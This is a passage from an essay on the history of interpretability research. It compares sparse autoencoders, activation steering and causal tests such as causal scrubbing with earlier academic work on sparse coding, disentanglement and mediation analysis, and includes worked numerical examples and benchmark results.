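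Anthropic is far better known than most university groups, so the rush to follow its work on sparse autoencoders could be an example of the Matthew effect. It could also have happened because Anthropic's results were more impressive. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare papers of similar quality. The sociologist Stephen Cole did this for physics, using later citations as the measure of quality, and found that papers by scientists with stronger reputations were recognized sooner.

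The effect can also harm newcomers. Merton reports that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane thought his student S. K. Roy deserved 95% of the credit for important experiments on rice. Because Roy had no doctorate, Haldane expected other people to decide that either the research was no good or Haldane had done it. A safety researcher who shares a good result on a forum, without a degree or a university position, might get much the same reception from academics.

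Credit can disappear without anyone acting unfairly. Merton uses the term "obliteration by incorporation" for cases where an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without naming its source. He considers many such cases harmless because knowledgeable colleagues still know where the idea came from, but readers from another field may not. An experienced natural language researcher will notice that a new probe resembles an old one, but a student who entered the field through a 2022 tutorial probably won't, even though the student has the greater need for the old warnings about how probes can mislead.

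## Features inside neural networks: superposition, entanglement and sparse coding

Many units in a neural network respond to several unrelated things. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image model that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. They called such units polysemantic, or having several meanings. Someone who sees that this unit is active can't tell whether the picture contains a cat or a car, and the same ambiguity would be more serious in a unit that seemed to detect deception. Safety researchers' main explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, and their best-known remedy is the sparse autoencoder. Both have long histories outside AI safety.

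### The older ideas

As Casper noted, the idea of representing more concepts than there are units goes back at least to Thorpe's work in 1989. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field described small patches of natural photographs as sums of a few patterns from a learned list. The patterns were mostly short edges at particular angles, much like those that cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to. This technique is called sparse coding because each patch uses only a few of the available patterns. It is also called dictionary learning because the learned list of patterns is known as a dictionary.

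Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote about entanglement in 2012. They thought of data as the product of a few underlying factors, such as an object's position and the direction of the light, and wanted networks to represent each factor separately.

In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used the word "superposition" to describe the vectors that represent words in a language program. They found that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie" (a piece of clothing or a drawn match), was roughly a weighted sum of one vector for each meaning, and they recovered the meanings with sparse coding. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied the same technique to the activations of a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models.

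In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and connected it to disentanglement, distributed codes in neuroscience, and compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has components when most of those components are zero. They claimed only that, as far as they knew, nobody had unambiguously demonstrated feature superposition in a neural network before.

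Arora's group had come close by recovering about 2,000 meanings from vectors of a few hundred numbers, but nobody had a true list of the features in those vectors to check the result against. Elhage and colleagues used artificial data, so they knew exactly which features the network had to represent.

### Three features in two dimensions

Their model squeezes a list of features through a layer that is too small for it and then tries to recover the list:

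h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x contains the strengths of n features, h contains the activations of m units, with m smaller than n, and y is the attempt to recover x. Each column of the table of weights W is one feature's direction. Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between y and x.

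Suppose that there are three features but only two units. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so the network can't keep all three features fully apart. It can, however, place them 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the activations are (1, 0). Multiplying them by the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference from the overlap, and ReLU removes them, which recovers the features exactly. If the first two features are both present with a strength of 1, the result is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is half of each true strength. If all three are present with that strength, they cancel out and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present.

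This arrangement is worthwhile if the features rarely occur together. Let each feature be present with probability p, independently of the others, and let b be zero. The average squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. A network that gave two features a unit each and ignored the third would have an average squared error of p. If p is 0.05, the error is 0.004 with superposition and 0.05 without it. If p is 0.5, superposition does slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.50.

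Elhage and colleagues saw a similar change when they trained networks with two units and five features of unequal importance. When all the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature equal importance and still finds networks that overlap some features and drop others. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

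*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports Elhage and colleagues' measure of crowding, which is the number of units divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the three-feature example this is 2/3, so each feature has two thirds of a dimension.

The example also shows how superposition can make units polysemantic. The second unit's activation is 0.87(x₂ − x₃), so it depends on two features, and the first unit's depends on all three. But polysemantic units are not enough to infer superposition. Barez and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Victor Lecomte and colleagues, which showed that such units can arise even when there are enough units for every feature. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what to generalise from their small models to real networks.

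### Is superposition the same as entanglement?

Casper equated both polysemantic units and superposition with entanglement, which is about right for polysemantic units but too strong for superposition. Suppose a network has two units and represents two features along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both units respond to both features, so the representation is entangled, but it is not in superposition because it has no more features than dimensions. Anyone who knew the two directions could read off each feature without interference. With three features, there would be interference whatever directions the network used.

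Disentanglement researchers usually compressed each image into a short list of numbers, perhaps ten, and hoped each number would correspond to one factor. Safety researchers, by contrast, expected many more features than units and needed a method that could find them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a vector of activations, h, into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

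z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = Dz

Each column of D is the direction of one learned feature. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over a large collection of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty. ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the strengths, and λ determines how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

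Without the penalty, training the autoencoder would not favor a simple description. The three directions in the earlier example add up to zero, so strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) produce identical activations and the same reconstruction error. The penalty is λ for the first and 2.5λ for the second.

Autoencoders are usually trained with a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths rather than on the number of features in use, because small changes in a strength almost never alter that number, so it provides no useful gradient. Penalising the sum has two side effects. An autoencoder could lower its penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, so researchers usually fix the directions at length 1. The penalty also makes the strengths too low. For a single feature with a true strength of s, (s − z)² + λz is lowest at z = s − λ/2, so if λ is 0.2, a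 strength of 1 comes out as 0.9. Some newer autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths.

Classical sparse coding also balances reconstruction error against sparsity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes it as having the same basic mathematical template as sparse autoencoders. But sparse autoencoders work on a network's activations instead of photographs or sound. They also calculate the strengths, z, in a single step, whereas classical methods usually search for the best z separately for each example, which would take too long for a modern language model.

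The faster method can be less accurate. When the first two features in the example are both present, a search with nonnegative strengths and a tiny penalty finds almost exactly (1, 1, 0). No encoder of the form above can give the right strengths both for each feature alone and for every pair. This matters less if the features rarely occur together.

### What safety researchers reused and what they added

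Safety researchers who adopted sparse autoencoders mostly knew they were reusing earlier work. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described their work as "decomposing language models with dictionary learning", using the older field's term, and did not present dictionary learning as their own invention. Andrew Ng had already used "Sparse autoencoder" as the title of lecture notes in 2011. Safety researchers still cite the earlier work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) mentions Arora and Yun before Bricken, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) lists Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper among its references.

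The newer work eventually reached a much larger scale. Yun's group had studied BERT, a small model by current standards, and had mainly examined the texts that activated each feature. Bricken's group used an even smaller network with a single layer, which let them study the features closely, while Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues found readable features in small but more conventional language models. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features.

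Templeton's group also tested whether features affected the model's output. When they greatly increased the strength of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began claiming to be the bridge. Concern about safety clearly influenced which features they looked for, including ones related to deception, flattery and dangerous weapons. A feature for deception doesn't show that a model deceives anyone, though, because the model would also need such a feature to understand a novel about a liar.

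These causal tests are better evidence that networks use interpretable features than two research groups both finding such features. Both groups used methods that favour sparse descriptions, so they might have found these features even if the networks didn't use them. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. Finding such features in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training produced them.

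Experiments on large models also showed how much the method missed. Sharkey and colleagues describe one that replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but in the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate entry for every example would explain nothing.

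### An older warning about unsupervised learning

Disentanglement researchers had already had a serious setback. Their methods were unsupervised, meaning the training data had no labels for the factors present. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that such methods can't succeed without further assumptions about both the data and the model.

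Suppose that an image depends on two factors, z₁ for brightness and z₂ for size, and that these vary independently according to the same bell curve, with an average of zero. Now define two mixtures:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Exactly the same images could be generated from u₁ and u₂, although each mixes brightness with size. A program can't identify the real pair from the images alone.

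The theorem extends this to two or more independent factors z whose joint distribution has a probability density. There are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. Locatello and colleagues wrote that this would not surprise readers familiar with the literature on independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals, where similar results dated from 1999. Mainstream researchers had worked on disentanglement for years before anyone applied those results to it this clearly.

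The proof left open whether existing methods worked in practice because of assumptions built into them. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets, with six settings and 50 random seeds (which determine a network's starting weights) for each method. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models were good, but nobody could identify them without labels. The team also found no evidence that disentangled representations made later tasks easier to learn. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the paper, adds that different measures of disentanglement sometimes gave conflicting results about which models were disentangled.

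### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found something similar in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on activations from Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same data in the same order, and only their random seeds differed.

Since the features have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one autoencoder with one in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical. Only 42% of the features met this standard. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3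 8B, 30% did.

Training more autoencoders helped only a little. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an average autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so they were not just noise. A researcher who trained one autoencoder and found no feature for some dangerous behaviour might have found one with another seed.

Locatello's theorem did not predict these figures, because sparse autoencoders make the sort of assumption the theorem requires. If only one of two features is active at a time, with a strength of 1, the correct description has a total strength of 1. A description using diagonal mixtures, such as u₁ and u₂, has a total of 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours the correct one. The decoder can only add directions together, which also rules out most of the functions in the theorem. Under these assumptions, dictionary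 learning can sometimes recover the true directions, apart from their order and scale.

It can do so reliably only if the directions are close enough to perpendicular, and Barez and colleagues think this is unlikely in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a simpler case in which it fails. If two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can separate them without a further assumption. These problems are closely related to the one Locatello's group had described.

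Another explanation, from Paulo and Belrose, is that seeds give different results because the training objective has many local optima, or solutions that no small change can improve. Training could then stop at different solutions even if one were clearly the best. The theorem would not explain this, because it concerns cases where several answers fit the data equally well.

The experimental half of Locatello's paper is the closer precedent. Anyone who had read it would have known to train with several seeds before treating one result as the network's features. The January 2025 version of Paulo and Belrose's paper doesn't cite it or any other work on disentanglement. But some safety researchers had already compared seeds without needing the warning. In 2024 they found that autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries and the standard penalty shared over 90% of their features. Paulo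 and Belrose confirmed that autoencoders with this penalty were more stable than the newer ones that keep the k largest strengths. The 2024 result was apparently correct for the autoencoders tested, but it did not hold for the larger and newer ones.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Locatello and colleagues had also recommended that researchers show the practical benefits of their methods. In February 2025, about 16 months after Bricken's paper, Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders for such benefits on a large scale. They collected 113 sets of texts labeled yes or no, for example by whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and trained probes to predict the labels from a language model's activations.

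Some probes used the activations directly. Others used a few features from a sparse autoencoder, those whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The main baseline was logistic regression, one of the oldest and simplest methods. The team expected autoencoder features to help most in difficult conditions, since a probe that starts from meaningful concepts should need fewer examples.

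To make the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, chooses the one that does best on a validation set, and then applies it to new data. Adding autoencoder probes to the options did not improve this person's results on average. With plenty of data, the practitioner would have chosen an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and overall accuracy would have fallen slightly. The probes also gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other. When some labels were wrong, they did no better than logistic regression in direct comparisons.

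They often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.64 when the team translated the texts into French, so it was closer to a feature for an English phrase than for the concept it seemed to represent.

The study also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look useful. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that used each feature's highest strength anywhere in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 of their datasets. When both the autoencoder probes and the baseline could use only the last word or word fragment, the autoencoder probes did better 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when only the autoencoder probes could use the whole text, then fell to 8.7%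 when the baseline also had a good way to use it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar results in March 2025. When it tried to detect harmful user requests, ordinary probes did better than probes based on sparse autoencoders, particularly on kinds of request missing from the training data. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Its leader, Neel Nanda, was also the senior author of Kantamneni's study, so the two results are not fully independent. Simpler methods also did better than sparse autoencoders on AxBench, a benchmark from academic researchers that mainly tests steering.

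Some of the effort spent improving sparse autoencoders was probably wasted. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that the newer ones were not significantly better for probing. Earlier comparisons with simple baselines might have redirected some of that work. However, the designers were mostly trying to reduce reconstruction error, and several succeeded. Reading about disentanglement may not have changed their plans either, since mainstream researchers had themselves produced at least six disentanglement methods before Locatello's group tested them together.

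### The defenders' replies

Kenny Peng and colleagues replied in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe learns from labels, so it can only detect a concept that someone has already thought to look for. An autoencoder learns without labels and has to cover many concepts at once, so it is unsurprising that a probe does better at the one task it was trained for.

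Kantamneni's study gives some support to this. By examining autoencoder features, the team found that a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences had many wrong labels. They also found that in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop, an accidental clue to their source. Logistic regression could reveal both problems, but the team tried it only after finding them with the autoencoder. They acknowledge that an autoencoder can separate many independent features where a simple probe finds only one, and do not consider their results a wholesale critique of autoencoders.

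This reply implies that the method is less useful for safety than early enthusiasts hoped. They wanted to list all of a model's features and so check that it would never lie. A method that finds a different list with each random seed can still suggest things to investigate, but it can't establish that a dangerous feature is absent. Potts, who defends interpretability research in general, wrote in August 2025 that he still couldn't point to a success story in AI safety.

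By 2026 sparse autoencoders were a standard tool, though with a more modest purpose than before. Barez and colleagues recommend them for exploring what a model might represent, and suggest probes or other supervised methods when the concept is already known. They advise researchers to report how many features recur across random seeds, to check that changing a feature changes the model's behaviour, and to treat a set of features as one approximate description among several.

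Some researchers now change the language model instead of only analysing it afterwards. In one recent approach, they train the model together with an autoencoder and push the autoencoder's directions towards right angles, which makes it easier to recover the same features each time. This is much closer to the older disentanglement work that Casper praised.

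## Changing and testing a model's internal activations

Researchers can change a network's activations while it runs, either to control what it writes or to check an explanation of its behaviour. AI safety researchers published methods for both purposes in 2022 and 2023, but in each case mainstream researchers had already published similar work.

### Steering with two prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, described a very simple way to steer a language model. They choose two short prompts that differ in the desired respect, such as "Love" and "Hate", run the model on each, and record the activations that enter one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two records. When the model later processes a user's text, they add a multiple of this vector at the same layer:

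h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h contains the activations for the user's text, h₊ and h₋ contain those for the two prompts, and c sets the strength. Suppose a layer has only two units, and "Love" produces the activations (4, 1) while "Hate" produces (1, 3). The steering vector is then (3, −2). If the user's text produces (2, 6) and c is 2, the steered activations are (8, 2).

The weights stay the same, and the later layers process the altered activations as usual. The team's early experiments used GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600 of these activations for each word or word fragment. The team added the vector only at the beginning of the text. When they added the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult.

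### Earlier arithmetic on representations

The best-known ancestor of this method is word2vec, a 2013 program that represents each word as a vector. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of such analogies in later steering methods, and they trace the analogies to older research on word meaning. They also recall early criticisms that a word's frequency strongly affected its vector and that some interesting properties of the vectors did not predict how well a program using them performed.

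Researchers on image models soon did the same thing with pictures. In 2016 Tom White made a "smile vector" by subtracting the average representation of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones. He had to balance the two groups by gender, because otherwise adding a smile also made a face less masculine. A pair of prompts can also differ in unintended ways. GPT-2 treats "Love" as one fragment and "Hate" as two, so Turner's team padded the shorter prompt with a space.

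For language models, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues published a method called plug-and-play control in 2020. It repeatedly adjusts the model's activations to raise a separate classifier's score for a desired property of the text, such as a positive tone. In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues used the term "steering vector" for a vector that makes a model produce a particular sentence. They found each vector by gradient descent, the same gradual adjustment used to train a network, and could change a sentence's tone by adding and subtracting these vectors.

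Later in 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues applied the arithmetic to weights. They trained an existing model further on a task and subtracted the old weights from the new ones. Adding this "task vector" to the original model's weights improves the model at the task. Subtracting it makes the model worse at the task, which is useful for reducing toxic text.

### Two teams in 2023

Kenneth Li and colleagues, a mostly academic team, wanted language models to give more truthful answers. They trained a probe on each attention head to find the heads whose activations best distinguished true statements from false ones. While the model wrote, they shifted those heads' activations in the direction associated with true statements. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this method raised one model's truthfulness score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

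Turner and colleagues wrote that Li's team had developed its method independently. Turner's team needed only two prompts instead of dozens of labelled examples, and tried a wider range of goals. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2 XL's continuations contained words related to weddings, compared with about 2% without it. The vector also made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings, without making it noticeably worse at predicting other sentences.

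The results on toxic language were less impressive. Steering reduced the average toxicity of a model called OPT from 0.134 to 0.112, but its text became less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. For the newer LLaMA-3, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. Steering did better than prompting on OPT, since asking the model for inoffensive text raised its toxicity to 0.200. But OPT had little training in following instructions, so this result is weak evidence of how well prompting would work on a modern chatbot.

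### The argument under the post

Turner's team had first presented the method in a forum post in May 2023. They acknowledged that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to their activations, but claimed to be the first to do so without using optimisation to find the vectors. In the conclusion, however, they called the technique "a brand new way to interact with language models". One reader considered it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen, and thought it had lowered his estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point.

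Dan Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, asked for a more thorough discussion of related work. He wrote that empirical papers usually mention at least ten earlier works, and that he had spent many minutes looking for Ilharco's paper on task vectors before finding one sentence about it in a footnote. A moderator counted the references and replied that there were already about ten. An odd formatting break had made the related work section seem to end after two papers. The post cited 14, including word2vec, White's smile vector and Subramani's paper, though some were in footnotes.

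Hendrycks was wrong about the number of references, but he had a better argument about their depth. He said that when two methods are this similar, the later paper should explain the difference in some detail and preferably compare them in experiments. He also asked what it would mean if researchers who weren't motivated by existential risk had already come up with much the same idea, and whether the forum could recognise progress made elsewhere. The moderator answered that one of Hendrycks's own papers covered most related work in half a sentence each.

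Another commenter defended Turner's method because it needs only a run of the model on each prompt, while task vectors require further training on a lot of data. The commenter added that Ilharco's team had not invented weight arithmetic either, since users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been combining weights for months. Hendrycks accepted that Turner's method needed fewer resources and asked whether it was also less effective, which nobody in the discussion could answer.

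The most useful criticism came from a reader who spent about an hour laying out the relevant literature. He thought Turner's team had adapted well-explored ideas to a use that particularly interested them. He saw changing weights and changing activations as variations on one idea, and taking a simple average as roughly equivalent to a single step of gradient descent, so he thought the post's language could mislead people who knew only the forum. He also blamed the forum for how few experts raised such points, saying that those who did tended to get a hostile response.

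Turner's team moved the related work out of the footnotes, divided it under headings and added a paragraph on task vectors. They had already dropped the name "algebraic value editing" for the technique after a reader called it pretentious. Their later paper includes a table classifying earlier methods by whether they change weights or activations and by how they find the change. It still omits the experiment Hendrycks wanted. Turner and colleagues say they left out comparisons with further training because they were interested in lighter methods.

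Informal publication also had advantages here, because readers ran small tests that a conference referee would probably not have run. The team reported spending about an hour trying and failing to find a vector that would make GPT-2 write French. A reader soon posted one that worked, although the French was terrible because the model had never learned the language properly. Another reader doubted that subtracting "Hate" was necessary, so he rated texts without knowing which vector had produced them. He rated the text from "Love" alone as more loving 15 times and the text from "Love" minus "Hate" as more loving 12 times.

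Hendrycks himself co-wrote the paper that Belinkov criticised a few months later, so caring about references evidently does not guarantee finding the right ones.

### Steering compared with asking

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) published a large comparison of steering methods about 20 months after the post. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two layers in each of two small language models from Google's Gemma 2 family. For every concept, they had another model write 72 texts that expressed it and collected 72 ordinary answers for contrast. Most of the methods could learn from these examples. They then tested whether each method could make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

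A language model gave every answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a steered model gets no credit for writing fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge when the user asked for a recipe. The team used half of the instructions to choose the strength of each steering vector and tested it on the rest.

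The table gives average results for some of the methods. It also shows how well each method detected the concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | describes the concept in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | learns a small change to the activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | learns a small change to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
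| ReFT-r1 | learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | subtracts the average activations of the two sets of texts | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | uses the direction of an existing feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | uses the direction that best separates the two sets | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered best, and its lead was larger on the larger model. It scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while difference in means stayed at about 0.24. Difference in means is the closest of these methods to Turner's, but it averages over many texts and adds the vector at every position, so the benchmark did not exactly test Turner's two-prompt version.

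The probe was among the best methods at detecting a concept but among the worst at producing one, so successful detection does not prove that a direction controls behaviour. Detection was also easier than it may seem. A method that only counted words scored 0.914, because texts that a model writes to express a concept tend to contain telltale words.

How far steering fell behind prompting in *AxBench* depends on which methods count as steering. Wu and colleagues classed LoReFT as a fine-tuning method. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classed it as activation steering because it changes activations and leaves the original weights alone. On that definition, the best steering method in *AxBench* came much closer to prompting.

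Later work improved the results further. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's score by using labelled examples to select and name the features. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) introduced a method that learns to imitate the changes a prompt makes to the activations and varies the strength of those changes from word to word. The method beat prompting on the two *AxBench* tasks where the team tried it because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant.

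Yang and colleagues examined such side effects more broadly. They compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured what happened to general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests as well as fluency. On neither model did any activation steering method have a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more overall damage. (They gave eleven measures of damage equal weight, and someone who cared mainly about one of them might prefer a different method.)

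They also tried the steered smaller model on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Difference in means added the concept about as strongly as in English, but the loss of relevance more than doubled, from 0.27 to 0.61 points. But the method kept much of its effect when it had only a few examples to learn from, which supports the claim that simple subtraction requires few resources. Steering also has an adjustable strength, which a written instruction lacks.

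These results do not settle whether steering is useful for safety. Most of the concepts came from sparse autoencoders' feature lists and tend to be shallow, often relating to particular words. Safety researchers are more likely to care about cases where asking does not work, for example because a user has talked the model out of its instructions. But the benchmarks do show that early enthusiasm for steering went well beyond the evidence. *AxBench* came from a Stanford group with a background in natural language processing, although Open Philanthropy, a charity that funds much AI safety research, partly paid for it.

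### What the second arrival added to steering

Turner's method, like the older work, subtracts one representation from another and adds the difference to a third. The operation is the same whether the representations come from words, faces or prompts. The method is not simply a late rediscovery, since the team cited most of its predecessors. The team had also come to the idea partly through its own earlier work on a small network that steered a mouse through a maze. Subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese gave a vector that could be used to make the mouse ignore the cheese.

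Li's team is a better candidate for simultaneous discovery. The two teams pursued different goals, chose their vectors differently and tested different models, so they were unlikely to share a programming error or a misleading dataset. Both assumed that networks represent concepts as directions, an idea they could have learned from the same papers. Even so, their success is evidence that simple directions can change what a model writes, though not that steering works better than asking the model.

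Little of this work repeated what was already known. Subramani's vectors had required a separate search for each sentence, and nobody had shown that the difference between two ordinary prompts would be enough. The delay in making good comparisons probably did more harm than the repetition. If Turner's team had run the experiment that Hendrycks asked for in 2023, later researchers would have had a better idea of which methods were worth improving.

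### Three tests on one small circuit

Changing activations can also show whether an explanation of a network is right. Suppose someone suggests that a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, by computing x + y in unit A, copying z to unit B, and outputting A + B. A different network might instead use A for x + z and B for y. Both networks always give the right answer, so testing only their inputs and outputs can't tell them apart.

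In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to language models. Social scientists and epidemiologists use this method to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In the suggested network, changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 2, 3) raises the output from 6 to 9, a total effect of 3. Keeping the original input but changing A from 3 to 6, its value under the changed input, also raises the output to 9, so the indirect effect through A is 3. Using the changed input but holding A at 3 leaves the output at 6, so the direct effect is zero and all of the effect of x passes through A.

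The test measures the size of an effect and sets no threshold that an explanation has to meet. In the rival network, A would rise from 4 to 7 and the indirect effect would again be 3. The test shows that A carries information about x, but not what A does with it. This was enough for Vig's team, who wanted to know which parts of GPT-2 were responsible for gender stereotypes. They changed "nurse" to "man" in sentences such as "The nurse said that" and measured the relative probabilities of "he" and "she". A small part of the network was responsible for most of the effect.

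In 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues used causal abstraction to test more specific explanations. An explanation in this approach is a simpler causal model, and each of its variables must match part of the network. Here the simple model has a variable for x + y, which is matched to A. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but takes A's value from a run on (4, 5, 9). The simple model predicts an output of (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. The suggested network passes because it gives 9 + 3 = 12, while the rival gives (4 + 9) + 2 = 15 and fails.

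A perfect explanation would predict the output correctly for every such swap. Explanations of real networks seldom do, and later studies usually report the percentage of correct predictions. Geiger's team used the method on networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on BERT matched parts of a logical procedure the team had written down, but the team found no sign of the procedure in a simpler network.

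Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the non-profit Redwood Research published causal scrubbing on a forum in December 2022. The method makes swaps that should leave the output unchanged. If A depends only on x + y, it should have the same value for all inputs with the same x + y. For the input (1, 2, 3), a researcher could take A from a run on (3, 0, 7) and B from a run on (8, 4, 3). The suggested network still gives 3 + 3 = 6, but the rival gives 10 + 4 = 14.

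For a language model, the researcher makes random swaps like this throughout the network and measures the average loss, L, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. The usual score is

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the unmodified model, and L_random is the loss when its outputs are unrelated to its inputs. If L_model is 2, L_random is 5 and the scrubbed loss is 2.6, the explanation accounts for 2.4 / 3 = 80% of the performance. Researchers have to decide for themselves whether 80% is good enough.

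### Where the tests differ

In 2023, Erik Jenner and two colleagues, one of whom had worked on causal scrubbing, compared that method with causal abstraction. Both methods test a specific hypothesis by moving activations from one run to another, and both reject the rival network in the example. They differ in how they treat whatever the hypothesis leaves out.

Suppose the network splits z between B and a third unit, C, with each holding half, so the output is A + B + C. The claim that A holds x + y is still correct, and it passes Geiger's test because swapping A changes the output as predicted. But if a researcher offers A and B as the complete explanation, causal scrubbing also replaces C with its value from a random input. If z is 9 in that input, the output for (1, 2, 3) becomes 3 + 1.5 + 4.5 = 9 instead of 6. Swapping B in Geiger's test would also expose this mistake, but causal scrubbing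 exposes it without anyone having to suspect B.

Causal scrubbing has its own weaknesses. It exchanges only values that are equivalent under the hypothesis, so it doesn't check whether a different value of A would change the output in the predicted way. A hypothesis in which every unit depends on the exact values of x, y and z gets a perfect score, because no two different inputs are equivalent and the method changes nothing. The score is also an average, so unusually good predictions on some texts can hide bad ones on others.

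Passing several of these tests is better than passing one, but they share a possible source of error. All of them can combine activations from different runs in ways that no real input would produce. A large network may then behave in ways it otherwise never would, which could make the results of every test misleading.

### How the separate lines came together

Vig's mediation analysis is the same method as the activation patching that Nanda credited to ROME. Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction use closely related methods to address the same question, but their standards of success differ, and neither is just a new name for the other.

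It is doubtful that causal scrubbing was developed independently. Geiger's paper had been public for about 18 months, and safety researchers were already using activation patching, which they had learned from academic work. Even if Chan's team devised its test without reading Geiger, it probably did not reinvent the basic operation. Independent invention of a testing method also wouldn't tell us much about neural networks.

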